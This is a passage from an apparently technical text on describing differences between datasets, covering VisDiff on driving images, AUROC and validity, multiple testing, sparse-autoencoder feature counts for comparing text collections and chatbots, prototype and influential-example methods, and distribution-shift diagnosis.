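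As a shortcut, they also tried subtracting the mean features of one sample from those of the other and having a language model put the result into words. This worked for differences in style, because "clip art of a dog" minus "a dog" leaves "clip art". It failed for most other differences, since "cat" minus "dog" has no obvious meaning.

In its best-known application, VisDiff compared ImageNet with ImageNetV2, a later collection meant to replicate it. Classifiers trained on ImageNet lose 11 to 14% accuracy on the new images, for reasons that had been unclear. The highest-scoring statement about ImageNetV2 was "photos taken from Instagram". The images came from Flickr, so the statement is best read as describing a style. They were uploaded between 2012 and 2014, when Instagram was growing from 50 to 300 million users, and the ImageNet photographs are older. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that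 this age difference contributes to the loss of accuracy, but they did not test this.

### Comparing street scenes object by object

A photograph of a street contains many people, vehicles and signs, so a description of the whole image easily leaves out the one that matters. Truetsch and colleagues adapted VisDiff to driving data by comparing single objects:

1. Find the objects in every image, with existing labels or a detection model. Cut out a patch around each one, 50% larger than the object's own box, and mark the object with a red frame.
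2. Divide the patches of one kind of object into a target set and a reference set, for example pedestrians in the new city and pedestrians in the old one.
3. Pick 20 patches at random from each set and show them to Qwen3-VL, an open model that accepts both images and text. Ask it for ten statements that are truer of the target set.
4. Repeat this twice with new random patches, for 30 statements in all.
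5. Compute how similar each statement is to every patch in both sets. The researchers used SigLIP 2, which places images and text in a common feature space as CLIP does.
6. Sort the statements by AUROC.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random patch from the target set has a higher similarity to the statement than a random patch from the reference set. Suppose three target patches have similarities of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.12 to "a person wearing a work vest", and three reference patches have 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The first two target patches score higher than all three reference patches, and the third scores higher only than the one at 0.10. The target patch therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.78. A value of 0.5 means that the statement does not separate the sets, and 1 means that every target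 patch scores higher than every reference patch. AUROC depends only on the order of the similarities, so nobody has to choose a threshold above which a vest counts as present.

AUROC is closely related to validity. Let the statement be true of a share $a$ of the target set and a share $b$ of the reference set, and let $q$ be the probability that a patch for which it is true scores higher than one for which it is false. If the scores do not otherwise depend on which set a patch comes from, then

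$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\tfrac12+(a-b)\,\big(q-\tfrac12\big).$$

If 12% of pedestrians in one city wear work vests and 3% do in the other, a perfect scoring model ($q=1$) gives an AUROC of 0.545. Real scoring models make mistakes. *CAPTOR* (2026) tested how well CLIP ranks 5,000 photographs by whether they contain a given thing, and the average $q$ across 77 kinds of things was 0.903. With that $q$, the AUROC for the vests drops to 0.536.

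### Accuracy on driving images

Truetsch and colleagues built AD-Diff Bench, which has three kinds of image pairs, to measure how often the method finds a known difference. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each statement against the correct answer, with 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average score of the first statement and of the best among the first five, for the proposer that works directly from the images.

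| Kind of pair | Pairs | How the researchers collected the images | First statement | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-scraped | 180 | First 100 results of an image search for each of two descriptions | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Annotation-filtered | 60 | Patches from three driving datasets, divided by existing labels | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| CLIP-filtered | 80 | The 100 driving patches closest to a keyword, compared with random patches of the same kind of object | 0.64 | 0.80 |

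The method does worse on driving data partly because the patches are small and often blurred, noisy or dark. Some of the labelled differences are also hard for people to see, such as that between a parked car and a stopped car with the driver inside. The CLIP-filtered result may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because CLIP selected those patches by their similarity to a keyword and a closely related model later ranked the statements in the same way. Differences that such models cannot recognise therefore had little chance of entering the test.

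When the proposer was given captions instead of images, the scores were about the same (0.70, 0.60 and 0.63). Subtracting the means again did much worse (0.33, 0.20 and 0.41). *ImageSet2Text* (2025) instead gave VisDiff's proposer a graph summarizing each whole set, which improved the results in five of six cases.

The scores depend on the language model that judged the answers. When the researchers rated more than 1,000 statements by hand, the model's score matched theirs in 80.3% of cases, with an average error of 0.104. These figures imply that nearly all the disagreements were by half a point, and that only about 1% of statements had scores that differed by a full point. The model is therefore accurate enough to show that the driving patches are harder than web images, but a gap of 0.03 between two proposers means little. The hand-rated statements came from VisDiff's general benchmark,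 so the agreement on driving images could be different.

### Rare differences

In most pairs of the benchmark, nearly every image in the target set fits the correct statement. Two cities are rarely so different. Truetsch and colleagues therefore diluted 39 of the annotation-filtered pairs by adding images from a third set to both sides. The *concentration* is the share of original images that remain:

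$$c=\frac{n_S}{n_S+n_D},$$

where $n_S$ is the number of original images and $n_D$ the number added. Accuracy stayed about the same until half the images were irrelevant and then fell quickly. None of the methods was reliable at very low concentrations.

Many differences that matter for safety are far rarer than that. A driving system has to recognise ambulances, but in nuImages, one of the three driving datasets, they make up only 42 of 784,444 vehicle annotations, or about one in 18,700.

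Both steps of the method fail at this level. The proposer receives at most 60 patches from the target set, so the chance that any of them shows an ambulance is about 0.3%. Even if one patch in a hundred showed an ambulance, the proposer would receive none of those patches more than half the time. A user could write the statement "an ambulance" and have the ranker score it on every patch, but only if they had already thought of ambulances.

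The ranker would not find much either. If ambulances made up one in 18,700 vehicles in the target set and were absent from the reference set, a perfect scoring model would give an AUROC of 0.50003. With 784,444 patches on each side, the random order of the other vehicles moves the AUROC by about 0.0005, nearly 20 times the ambulances' effect. Averaging over all patches hides the difference, even though a simple count of 42 ambulances against none would be overwhelming evidence of it.

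One way around this is to report how common a difference is separately from how consistent it is. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) does this for statements about how two language models answer the same prompts. The *frequency* is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appears, and the *accuracy* is how often, when it appears, it comes from the model named in the statement. For the ambulances, the frequency would be tiny and the accuracy 100%. This solves the problem in the ranker but not in the proposer. Methods based on sparse autoencoders avoid the proposer's small sample because they count learned features in every record.

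### Differences between identical sets

Dunlap and colleagues also made the task harder by swapping images between the two sets. A *purity* of 1 means no images were swapped. At a purity of 0.4, 30% of each set has been swapped, so if one set originally showed only cats and the other only dogs, the first is now 70% cats and the second 30%. At a purity of 0, each set is half cats and half dogs, so there is no difference to describe. VisDiff's first statement was right for 63% of the hard pairs at a purity of 1, 49% at 0.4 and almost none at 0.

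In these tests, purity and concentration both equal the validity of the correct statement if that statement fits all the original target images and no others. This may explain why Truetsch and colleagues found that the two affect accuracy similarly. Accuracy changed little as either fell to about 0.5, then dropped steeply below that.

The exception was a one-step method, in which a single model looks at 100 images from each set, proposes differences and ranks them itself. At a purity of 0, this method still named the original difference in 35% of cases. These answers are false positives, because the sets no longer differ in that respect. They look like successes on the benchmark because they match the recorded answer, but a developer who received one would believe something false about the data. The researchers suggest that the model noticed two clusters of images, such as cats and dogs,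 and described the contrast between them, although both clusters were equally common in both sets.

The true false-positive rate is probably higher than 35%, because the score counts only statements that match the original difference, while at a purity of 0 every reported difference is wrong. For the same reason, a score near zero does not prove that a method reports no difference when the sets are alike, because it may have reported some other difference. VisDiff at least discards statements whose scores do not differ significantly between the sets. The one-step method did much better on the undiluted annotation-filtered pairs (0.53, close to the two-step method's 0.56), and it is far faster on large datasets. It could be used to suggest differences quickly if a separate step tested them.

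### Pedestrians in Boston and Singapore

Truetsch and colleagues also tried the method on a case without a known answer. They imagined a company that wants to expand from Boston to Singapore, and compared pedestrians in one district of each city, Seaport and Queenstown, using patches from nuImages. They looked for evidence on the eight highest-ranked statements in the dataset's labels and in outside sources such as public statistics, and found support for all eight.

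Five of the statements concerned construction work, including "people wearing work vests" and "people in construction zones". Another was "people wearing t-shirts", which fits Singapore's warmer climate (the average yearly temperature is 27.8 °C there and 11.0 °C in Boston). The company could act on the first finding by testing how well its system recognises construction workers, who may have been rare in its training data.

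The AUROCs for these three statements were only 0.541 to 0.547. Given one random pedestrian from each city, the similarity to "people wearing work vests" would be higher for the one from Singapore about 54 or 55 times in 100. This is expected, since most people in Singapore do not wear work vests either. By the formula above, these AUROCs imply a gap of about 8 to 9 percentage points if the scoring model is perfect, and about 10 to 12 if it is as accurate as CLIP was in *CAPTOR*'s test. A low AUROC can therefore reflect a real difference that affects a minority of the images.

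An AUROC of 0.541 could also arise by chance, or from a slight shift in the scores of all patches from one city, without any difference in clothing. Chance is an unlikely explanation if each set has at least 1,000 patches, since at that size it gives the AUROC a standard deviation of only about 0.013. *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) describes an effect that could shift the scores. "A person wearing a vest" and "a person wearing a coat" share most of their content, and when a model compares different images with either caption, it gives a higher score to the image closer to that shared content. If the camera in Singapore showed people larger or more clearly, the score for vests could rise there even if vests were equally common in both cities. Comparing the two captions within each image avoids this problem.

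The outside evidence makes this explanation less likely for the eight statements. It is weaker evidence than a count, because the researchers looked for support after they had seen the statements. A warm climate also makes T-shirts more likely but doesn't show how many people in these patches wore them. The example is compatible with the dilution test, where accuracy was low for gaps of this size, because the benchmark accepts only one answer, while here any true statement about the many differences between the two cities counted. The eight statements show that the method can find some of the differences, but not that it would find a particular one.

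Like transport maps, the statements describe a difference without explaining its cause. For example, when Zhong and colleagues compared happy moments described by women and men, women mentioned children or family more often. But they warn that women might simply mention people of all kinds more often.

### Many statements tested at once

A proposer always generates statements, whether or not the datasets differ. Even if 30 statements were all false, a test with the usual threshold of 0.05 would accept one or two of them on average. VisDiff uses this threshold without adjusting it for the number of statements. It also scores the statements partly on the same images used to generate them. This has little effect for large datasets, but it matters for sets of 100 images, where the three samples used to generate statements can cover more than half of the set.

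Holding back part of the data addresses the second problem. Zhong and colleagues split each of their text collections in half, proposed statements from one half and had people check them on the other. To account for testing many statements, they used the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*. It sorts the p-values of $m$ tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, and accepts the first $k$ statements. If the tests are independent, the share of false statements among those accepted is at most $q$ on average.

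Their system had produced 3,296 statements about 675 pairs of text collections. Having people check just 21 of them cost about $1,500, and 13 passed at $q=10\%$. The researchers had picked statements that seemed likely to pass, so this result is not a fair estimate of how many of the 3,296 are true. For "mentions lack of legroom", in reviews of a low-price airline compared with its parent company, the model that had first scored the statements estimated a validity of 0.38, while people's answers gave 0.16. The model's estimate was also higher for the other four statements that the researchers discuss in detail. The model and people agreed better on how the statements ranked, with a correlation of 0.71, so the model's scores are more useful for deciding which statements to check than for measuring a difference.

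Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, show how important it is to test a proposed difference. They compared language models' answers before and after each model was changed. For each group of related prompts, one model read 20 pairs of answers and proposed a difference. Another model then used that description to guess which version had written answers to held-out prompts. The researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with $q=5\%$ to limit false discoveries.

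On prompts about personality and values, the method proposed 135 differences for each change. An average of 108 passed the test when the change was training on worked reasoning, and none passed when it was training to forget the Harry Potter books. Without the test, both changes would have appeared to produce 135 differences. The model trained to forget the books had changed in other respects, since about ten of 50 statements passed on prompts that asked it to complete factual sentences. Results on one set of prompts are therefore weak evidence about results on others.

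A statement that passes helps tell the versions apart, but Pope and colleagues caution that parts of it may be inaccurate. Their statements often combine several claims about tone, content and style, and one true claim can be enough for the whole statement to pass. Short statements with a single claim are easier to test.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) studied how often tests select false patterns among statements about where a language model makes mistakes, such as "the question is long". They shuffled the mistakes at random, so that any pattern was false, and tested 41 statements on 115 questions. Their own method, which sets its threshold using shuffled labels, selected at least one false pattern in 23.0% of repetitions. Requiring the pattern to appear again in held-back questions lowered this to 8.5%. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, at $q=10\%$,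 the rate was 4.6% without that requirement and 1.4% with it.

They then simulated one real pattern among the false ones. When the pattern raised the error rate by 15 percentage points, their method confirmed it in fewer than 10% of cases. The increase had to be at least 36 points for the method to confirm it in 80% of cases. Their samples had only 115 to 160 questions, and larger datasets would reveal smaller differences. But when a careful test on a small dataset finds no differences, that is poor evidence that the two sets are alike.

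### Differences the scoring model cannot see

Even with unlimited data, the ranker can only confirm differences that its scoring model can detect. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested VisDiff on 57 pairs of chest X-ray sets with differences that radiologists had approved. VisDiff's first statement was right in only 2% of cases. When they replaced its captioning model with one trained on chest X-rays, the right statement appeared somewhere in the list in 78% of cases but came first in only 10%. When they also replaced CLIP with a version trained on X-rays, the right statement was still in the list in 78% of cases, but it came first in 29%. The proposer had already found many of the differences, but general-purpose CLIP had ranked them too low.

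With further changes, including a closer look at parts of each image, accuracy reached 47%, and 23% on the hardest pairs. A developer with unusual images, such as thermal images, will probably have similar trouble.

CLIP also has trouble with ordinary photographs. Dunlap and colleagues report that it often ranks statements about position low, such as "a plant to the left of the couch". For a driving system, a cyclist's position relative to the car can matter more than the cyclist's clothes. Small changes in wording can also alter the score. In a comparison of birds and airplanes in the sky, "images of seagulls in flight" ranked above the more accurate "birds in flight". The researchers attribute this to a few extreme similarities, which is doubtful because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The embedding of "seagulls" may lie further from images of airplanes than the embedding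 of "birds" does.

Information can also be lost before it reaches the ranker. A proposer that works from captions cannot describe details the captions omit. VisDiff missed the difference between cupcakes with buttercream and cupcakes with fondant because the captions described both only in general terms. Proposers that take the images themselves as input avoid this loss.

The most convincing check is to measure the proposed difference with a tool that wasn't used to find it. VisDiff suggested that version 2 of the image generator Stable Diffusion puts frames or borders around its pictures more often than version 1. Dunlap and colleagues then used a standard edge detector to search the pictures for long, straight white lines, and found them in 13.6% of version 2's pictures and 5.4% of version 1's.

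## Comparing text datasets by counting learned features

A proposer that reads a few dozen records will usually miss a rare difference. An alternative is to label every record with thousands of properties and count how often each one occurs in the two datasets. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) makes this practical because it produces all of a text's labels from a single pass of a language model. Researchers have mostly used the approach on text, although *LatentDiff* (2026) applies SAEs to large image collections.

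### From a model's activity to named features

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. The list reflects the token's meaning in context, but a single number in it rarely means anything on its own.

An SAE is a small network that rewrites this list $x$ as a much longer list $a$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from it:

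$$a=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a+b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

The function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. Training adjusts the tables $W$ and the offsets $b$ so that $\hat{x}$ stays close to $x$ while only a few entries of $a$ are active. In the SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, $a$ has 65,536 entries. Each entry is a feature. Unlike the features behind FID, it usually has a recognisable meaning, because the tokens that activate it tend to have something in common. For the word "vest" in a sentence about road works, the active features might stand for clothing and construction.

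Nobody chooses these features in advance, so they have to be named afterwards. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a language model ten phrases that activate a feature and ten that do not, and had it describe what only the activating phrases share.

### Counting and subtracting

Jiang and colleagues compare two datasets as follows:

1. Feed every document to one *reader model*. They used Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE from the company Goodfire. The reader does not have to be the model that wrote the documents.
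2. Mark a feature as present in a document if at least one token activates it.
3. Compute the share of documents in each dataset that contain the feature.
4. Subtract one share from the other, and sort the features by the difference.
5. Take up to 200 features that differ by more than 3 percentage points, and rewrite their labels using examples from the datasets.
6. Have a language model condense these labels into at most ten statements.

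Suppose the developer with the two cities also has 1,000 written reports from safety drivers in each. A feature labelled "mentions of construction work" is present in 300 reports (30%) from the new city and 50 (5%) from the old one. The difference is 25 percentage points, so the feature would probably appear near the top of the list. With more than two datasets, the method subtracts the highest frequency among the others. If 28% of the reports from a third city mentioned construction work, the difference would fall to 2 points, and the feature would no longer distinguish the new city.

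Counting over every document helps most with properties that a small sample would miss. If 1% of 10,000 reports from the new city mention trams and none from the old city do, the count is 100 against 0. The 3-point threshold would discard this feature because the difference is only 1 point, so the user has to lower the threshold or sort features by statistical evidence instead. If the two datasets are the same size, a count of 100 against 0 would occur by chance less than once in a trillion times, which is strong evidence even when searching 65,536 features.

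Common features are more likely to differ by chance. If two sets of 1,000 documents come from the same source, the frequency of a feature present in half of all documents will differ by more than 3 percentage points about 18% of the time. Jiang and colleagues had a language model check each final statement against every document in the same datasets that had suggested it. This check can catch a wrong description, but it does little to rule out a chance difference.

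### Film genres and tones of answer

Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on differences they already knew. They compared film descriptions from one genre with 500 random descriptions from other genres. They also had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot answers in 13 tones, and compared each version with the originals. GPT-5 then judged how well the top five features matched the true genre or tone, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise.

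The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. For the casual tone, the top feature was "casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns", a clear match. For the organised tone, the top feature was about transitions between questions and answers in educational texts, which is related but not a clear match. For musicals, it was about developing a creative scenario, with no reference to music.

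A much simpler baseline, giving GPT-5 both datasets and asking for the main difference in one sentence, did about as well, scoring 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones. The judge was told to use the closest match when there were several descriptions, so the features seem to have had five attempts to the baseline's one. For a single large difference between two modest datasets, asking a language model directly is easier and at least as accurate.

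### How chatbots differ

The more demanding test compared how 2025 chatbots answered the same 1,000 prompts. Grok-4 offered further help 46.3 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which ranked second. GPT-OSS-120B used tables 38.1 points more often than the second-ranked model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 50.9 points more likely to open with an eager phrase such as "Of course!".

For their baselines, Jiang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the answers prompt by prompt, list the differences, and then either summarise the lists or name ten clusters of similar differences. On average, the statements from the feature counts described larger differences than those from either baseline. When one model was compared with many, more of the feature-count statements also proved accurate when checked. With only two sets of answers, the methods were about equally reliable, and the baselines sometimes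 covered slightly more of the answers.

The clustering baseline also found the two most striking results, with differences of 46.1 points for Grok-4's offers and 34.6 for GPT-OSS-120B's tables. The clearest advantage of the features was therefore cost, here in millions of tokens processed:

| Comparison | Feature counts | Read and summarise | Read and cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against many | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
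| Two related chatbots | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| One model with and without an added instruction | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The saving is largest with many models because each answer's features are computed once and reused in every later comparison, whereas the baselines have to process the answers again.

Jiang and colleagues also used the features to find a habit that a model had learned from its training data. In 10,000 examples used to train the open model Tulu-3, features for mathematics in the prompt often occurred together with features for hope in the answer, because many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers then tested new prompts and found that Tulu-3 had learned to write the phrase, even in answer to some coding questions, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never did. The language-model baseline had not found the pattern. This is stronger evidence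 for the method than the chatbot comparison, because the researchers confirmed the pattern on prompts they had not used to find it.

### A stronger baseline

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* disputes that the features find better differences. Jiang and colleagues had scored each statement by its verified frequency difference, which combines how often the behaviour appears with how reliably it points to the right model:

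$$\text{difference}=\text{frequency}\times(2\times\text{accuracy}-1).$$

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. A larger average difference can therefore come from behaviours that are common but unreliable.

The new study measured frequency and accuracy separately, on 500 prompts that neither method had used to generate statements. It also improved both methods. The reader model now received the prompt as well as the answer, since "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" and "Should I hurt my friend?". Over three pairs of models, the feature counts and the language-model baseline had similar accuracy and frequency, but they noticed different things:

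- One model had been trained on risky financial advice. Both methods found its harmful advice, but only the baseline noticed that its answers were far shorter, at 68 tokens on average instead of 496.
- In a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The baseline reported more tables, and the feature counts reported more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw them. Only the feature counts explicitly reported more mathematical notation.
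- Another model had been trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method found this, because the assumption hardly ever showed in the answers.

Features respond to single tokens in context, which is probably why they are good for finding symbols but poor for describing an answer as a whole. They still carry some information about length. For the third model, the counts for a feature linked to the end-of-text marker indicated shorter answers.

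In *Beyond Job Titles*, Cao, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the method to job advertisements, mostly for internships. One language model proposed differences between occupations, using either the advertisements alone or the advertisements with feature labels added. A second model checked these proposals on advertisements from companies left out of the first step. With the labels, the first model proposed that data scientists develop machine-learning models more often than data analysts do, and the second found this work in 48 of 98 data-scientist advertisements and 5 of 98 data-analyst advertisements. Without the labels, the first model still found several of the broad differences between occupations. The study also compared months, but none of those differences passed the correction for multiple tests.

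Counting features was also no longer cheaper. Naming features and generating statements for 86 comparisons cost $17.50, compared with $0.31 for reading the text alone. Each comparison could require labels for up to 200 features, while the advertisements were few and short. Counting features therefore saves money on large collections that will be compared repeatedly, but not on small ones.

### When the count is right and the name is wrong

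Cao and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy to choose which groups of advertisements to examine, then used the features to see how the groups differed. In one pair, a feature was active in 38 of the 39 advertisements in the first group and none of the 64 in the second. Its label was "health- and insurance-sector work", and the advertisements in the first group did mention genomics and drug development. In earlier comparisons, the same feature had received other labels, including "operational analytics". The counts are very strong evidence that the groups differ, but a developer who relied on an earlier label would have misunderstood how they differ.

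Researchers often check a label by having a second language model use it to predict which texts activate the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable the resulting scores are, using roughly 250 features from each of two language models. It varied the texts, the random examples, the model that writes the label and the label's wording. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the design of the SAE did.

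For three of the four scores tested, the ten best-labelled features in one random draw of examples overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores hardly changed, so a stable average doesn't show that the scores of individual features are reliable. The study measured whether scores are consistent, not whether the labels are right, but a score that changes this much cannot establish that any particular label is right. It is safer to read some of the documents that contain the feature, as Cao and colleagues did.

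### One property, several features

A feature can also fail to activate on text that has the property it represents. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes one cause, *feature absorption*. An SAE is trained to use few features, so when a specific feature such as "algebra" is active, the general feature "maths" may not be.

Suppose 40% of the documents in each of two datasets are about mathematics. In the first dataset, three quarters of these are about algebra, and in the second none are. If the "maths" feature does not activate on algebra, its frequency is 10% in the first dataset and 40% in the second. The method would show 30 percentage points less mathematics in the first, although the amounts are equal. To see what happened, a reader would have to consider the "maths" feature together with the "algebra" feature, which has a frequency of 30% in the first dataset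 and 0% in the second.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) found in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that such losses are common. They compared the features active on a noun, such as "shovel", before and after adding adjectives such as "yellow". Typically 20% to 60% of the noun's features switched off, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Absorption does not seem to be the whole explanation, because SAEs designed to reduce it behaved similarly. Counting over whole documents should reduce the problem, since a feature that is inactive on one word may be active on another, but this should help less when documents are short.

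### Missing features and the choice of reader

Counting features cannot reveal a property that the SAE has no feature for. Jiang and colleagues repeated their tests with a smaller reader, Gemma 2 2B, and an SAE with about 16,000 features. They had planted ten documents with unusual combinations of properties, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They found none of the combinations with the small SAE, which had no feature labelled "Croatian" or "Slavic". With a 65,000-feature SAE for the same reader, they recovered some of the combinations, but with much more noise than with the larger model.

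Even the main SAE had descriptions for only 61,521 of its 65,536 features. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because Goodfire removed many features for harmful content. If so, the method could miss the differences that matter most to someone checking a chatbot for safety.

Using a larger model to read the texts does not always help. Jiang and colleagues compared the SAEs for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama by checking how well newly written labels predicted where features were active. The larger model did better on chatbot answers, which resemble the conversations used to train both SAEs. The two models did not differ significantly on biology abstracts or a mixed collection of texts.

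The counts also depend on document length. If a feature is active on one token in 500, at random, in both datasets, it will be present in about 10% of documents with 55 tokens and 24% of documents with 140, even with no difference in content. Cao and colleagues met this problem in two sets of job requirements with median lengths of 55 and 140 tokens, where all ten groups of related features were less active in the shorter texts. For their main comparison, they therefore paired advertisements with similar formatting whose lengths differed by at most 25%.

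## Comparing datasets through examples and effects on a model

Counting features helps only if the features have reliable names. For photographs, voices or heart signals, a developer may learn more from a few well-chosen examples. Babbar and colleagues developed methods based on this idea in 2024. In their 2025 revision, they argue that statistics such as the Wasserstein distance are not enough for understanding a shift between datasets. One of their methods compares two datasets using *prototypes*, or typical records. Another finds *influential examples*, the records that do most to make the datasets differ in which features matter for a prediction.

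### Typical records and their neighbourhoods

A prototype can be a record that someone picks by hand, the centre of a cluster, or an example that a neural network learns. Babbar and colleagues assign every record in both datasets to its nearest prototype. For each prototype, they then compare the two datasets by the share of records assigned to it and the average distance of those records from it.

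Suppose the developer with the two cities picks a quiet street at noon, a crowded crossing and a street at night as prototypes. If the night street is the nearest prototype for 40% of the training photographs but 15% of the new ones, such scenes are 25 percentage points rarer in the new city. If the photographs assigned to the crossing are much further from it in the new city, crossings there look different, even if they are equally common. A kind of scene that exists only in the new city has no prototype, so it can only show up as a larger distance from one of these three.

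For the census data on men and women, Babbar and colleagues built nine prototypes from low, medium and high values of age and education among the men, and used a small decision tree to predict each prototype's income. The average distance to the assigned prototype was similar for both sexes, but a much smaller share of women than men was assigned to the prototype of a middle-aged graduate with a high predicted income.

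The researchers also used the two quantities to check whether simulated heart signals were realistic and occurred in the right proportions. They compared 3,000 simulated signals with 16,058 real smartwatch recordings. The simulated signals were about as close to their prototypes as the real ones were, but too many resembled one prototype and too few resembled two others. The simulator therefore produced realistic signals, but in the wrong proportions, and the researchers suggest adding more irregular noise.

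### Examples that change which features matter

The search for influential examples requires labels and a prediction task, such as predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It starts from each feature's *importance*, a measure of how much the feature contributes to a model's predictions.

Importance can depend on which model one happens to train. If streets are dark exactly when the lamps are on, one decision tree might use brightness and another the lamps, with equal accuracy. A developer who trained one tree per city could then find a difference in importance that came only from the choice of tree. Babbar and colleagues therefore average over all trees $f$ that are nearly as good as the best one:

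$$\ell(f)\le \min_{f'}\ell(f')+\epsilon .$$

Here $\ell$ is the tree's average error plus a penalty for its size, and $\epsilon$ is how much worse than the best a tree may be. The method has four steps:

1. Resample each dataset several times, and find all the near-optimal trees for each resample.
2. For every record, compute how much each feature contributes to each tree's prediction, and average the results over trees and resamples.
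3. Train a simple classifier to guess from these averages which dataset a record came from.
4. Estimate how much each record helps the classifier to separate the datasets, and report the records that help most. Removing them should bring the importances in the two datasets closer together.

In the census data, the 50 most influential women averaged 46 years of age and 13.4 years of education, compared with 36 and 9.9 for the women overall. Removing influential women brought the importance of education closer to its value for men, so these women explain why education predicts income differently for the two sexes. They don't account for the income gap, because 24% of them had a high income, compared with 10% of all the women in the comparison and 29% of the men. Removing them would slightly widen the gap.

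In a second case, the researchers divided credit records by an outside agency's risk score. In the group with scores above 70, about 26% of borrowers had defaulted. Among the 50 most influential borrowers in that group, 44 had defaulted, although they had long credit histories and almost no late payments. A lender could check these 50 files for errors or missing information, which is easier than interpreting a table of importances.

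### Prototypes learned from both datasets

Measuring the importance of individual pixels or sound values isn't useful, so for images and audio, Babbar and colleagues train a network to tell the two datasets apart. The network classifies each record by its similarity to a few learned prototypes from each dataset, and people then compare those prototypes.

They applied this to 928 recordings of human speakers and 864 machine-generated ones. Both sets contained the same two sentences, spoken in the same range of emotions. The researchers could not hear a clear difference. The network learned four human and three machine prototypes, each half a second long. Some of the human prototypes were silent, because people paused before speaking while the machine began at once. The machine's sound waves also had more regular peaks and smoother changes in loudness. The pause may partly reflect how the recordings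 were cut. Trimming the silence and retraining the network would test this.

For a medical case, the researchers built two sets of 48,899 mammograms each. Both contained 21,675 images of the same middle category of breast density. The remaining images showed denser tissue in one set and less dense tissue in the other. The four prototypes from each set showed this difference in density. The researchers resampled the patients five times and reached the same conclusion each time they repeated the analysis. But they had created the difference and knew what to look for, so the case is weak evidence that a radiologist would recognise an unknown difference from eight images.

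A collection of office and household objects is a stricter test because it has many differences to find. With 200 prototypes per dataset, the method found all 30 kinds of office object and 34 of the 35 kinds of household object, but somebody has to look through 400 pictures.

### How far the examples can be trusted

The influential examples were fairly stable. When Babbar and colleagues resampled one of the credit datasets five times, the ranking of the influential borrowers stayed similar. The selection also stabilized once the set of near-optimal trees contained roughly 100 models. Removing records aligned the importances at first, but beyond a certain number, further removals usually stopped helping or made the alignment worse. The researchers therefore recommend reporting only a small group, such as the top 1%.

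They also describe several ways in which their methods can fail:

- Prototypes capture enough differences to separate two datasets, but not necessarily all of them. A network that can recognise the new city by its trams has little reason to learn about an unfamiliar traffic sign.
- Nearby records in the network's feature space may not share the property a user has in mind. Some neighbourhoods in the object collection contained different objects drawn in the same style.
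- The score for how well prototypes cover a dataset can be high simply because there are very many prototypes.
- Finding all near-optimal models is expensive when there are many features.
- A correct explanation may concern something that nobody can change.

### Differences that harm a model

Suppose a model predicts whether a pedestrian at the kerb will cross, using only whether they have raised a hand. Half the pedestrians in each city raise a hand. In the old city, those who raise a hand always cross and the others always wait. In the new city, pedestrians raise a hand to wave the car through, so those who raise a hand wait and the others cross. If the photographs are otherwise the same, any distance between the two sets of photographs is 0, yet the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 0%.

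No method that uses only the photographs can find this difference. The search for influential examples uses labels, but it would miss the difference too, because the raised hand matters equally for prediction in both cities. A distance that included the label as another feature would at least be above 0.

Conversely, suppose pedestrians in the new city behave as they do in the old one, but brick houses replace the glass towers behind them. A distance computed on features that encode buildings could be very large, even though the model would still be right every time.

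An *input shift* changes how common different inputs are, as with the buildings. An *input-label shift* changes which label is likely for the same input, as with the raised hand. To separate their effects on accuracy, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares a model's errors on inputs that are common in both datasets. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of input $x$ in the old and new data, the comparison gives it a weight proportional to

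$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is small if either probability is small. After this weighting the inputs are alike, so any remaining gap in the errors comes from the labels.

In 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to tables of census and traffic data. These are the losses for a standard model that combines many decision trees:

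| Data | Change | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to input-label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving home | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
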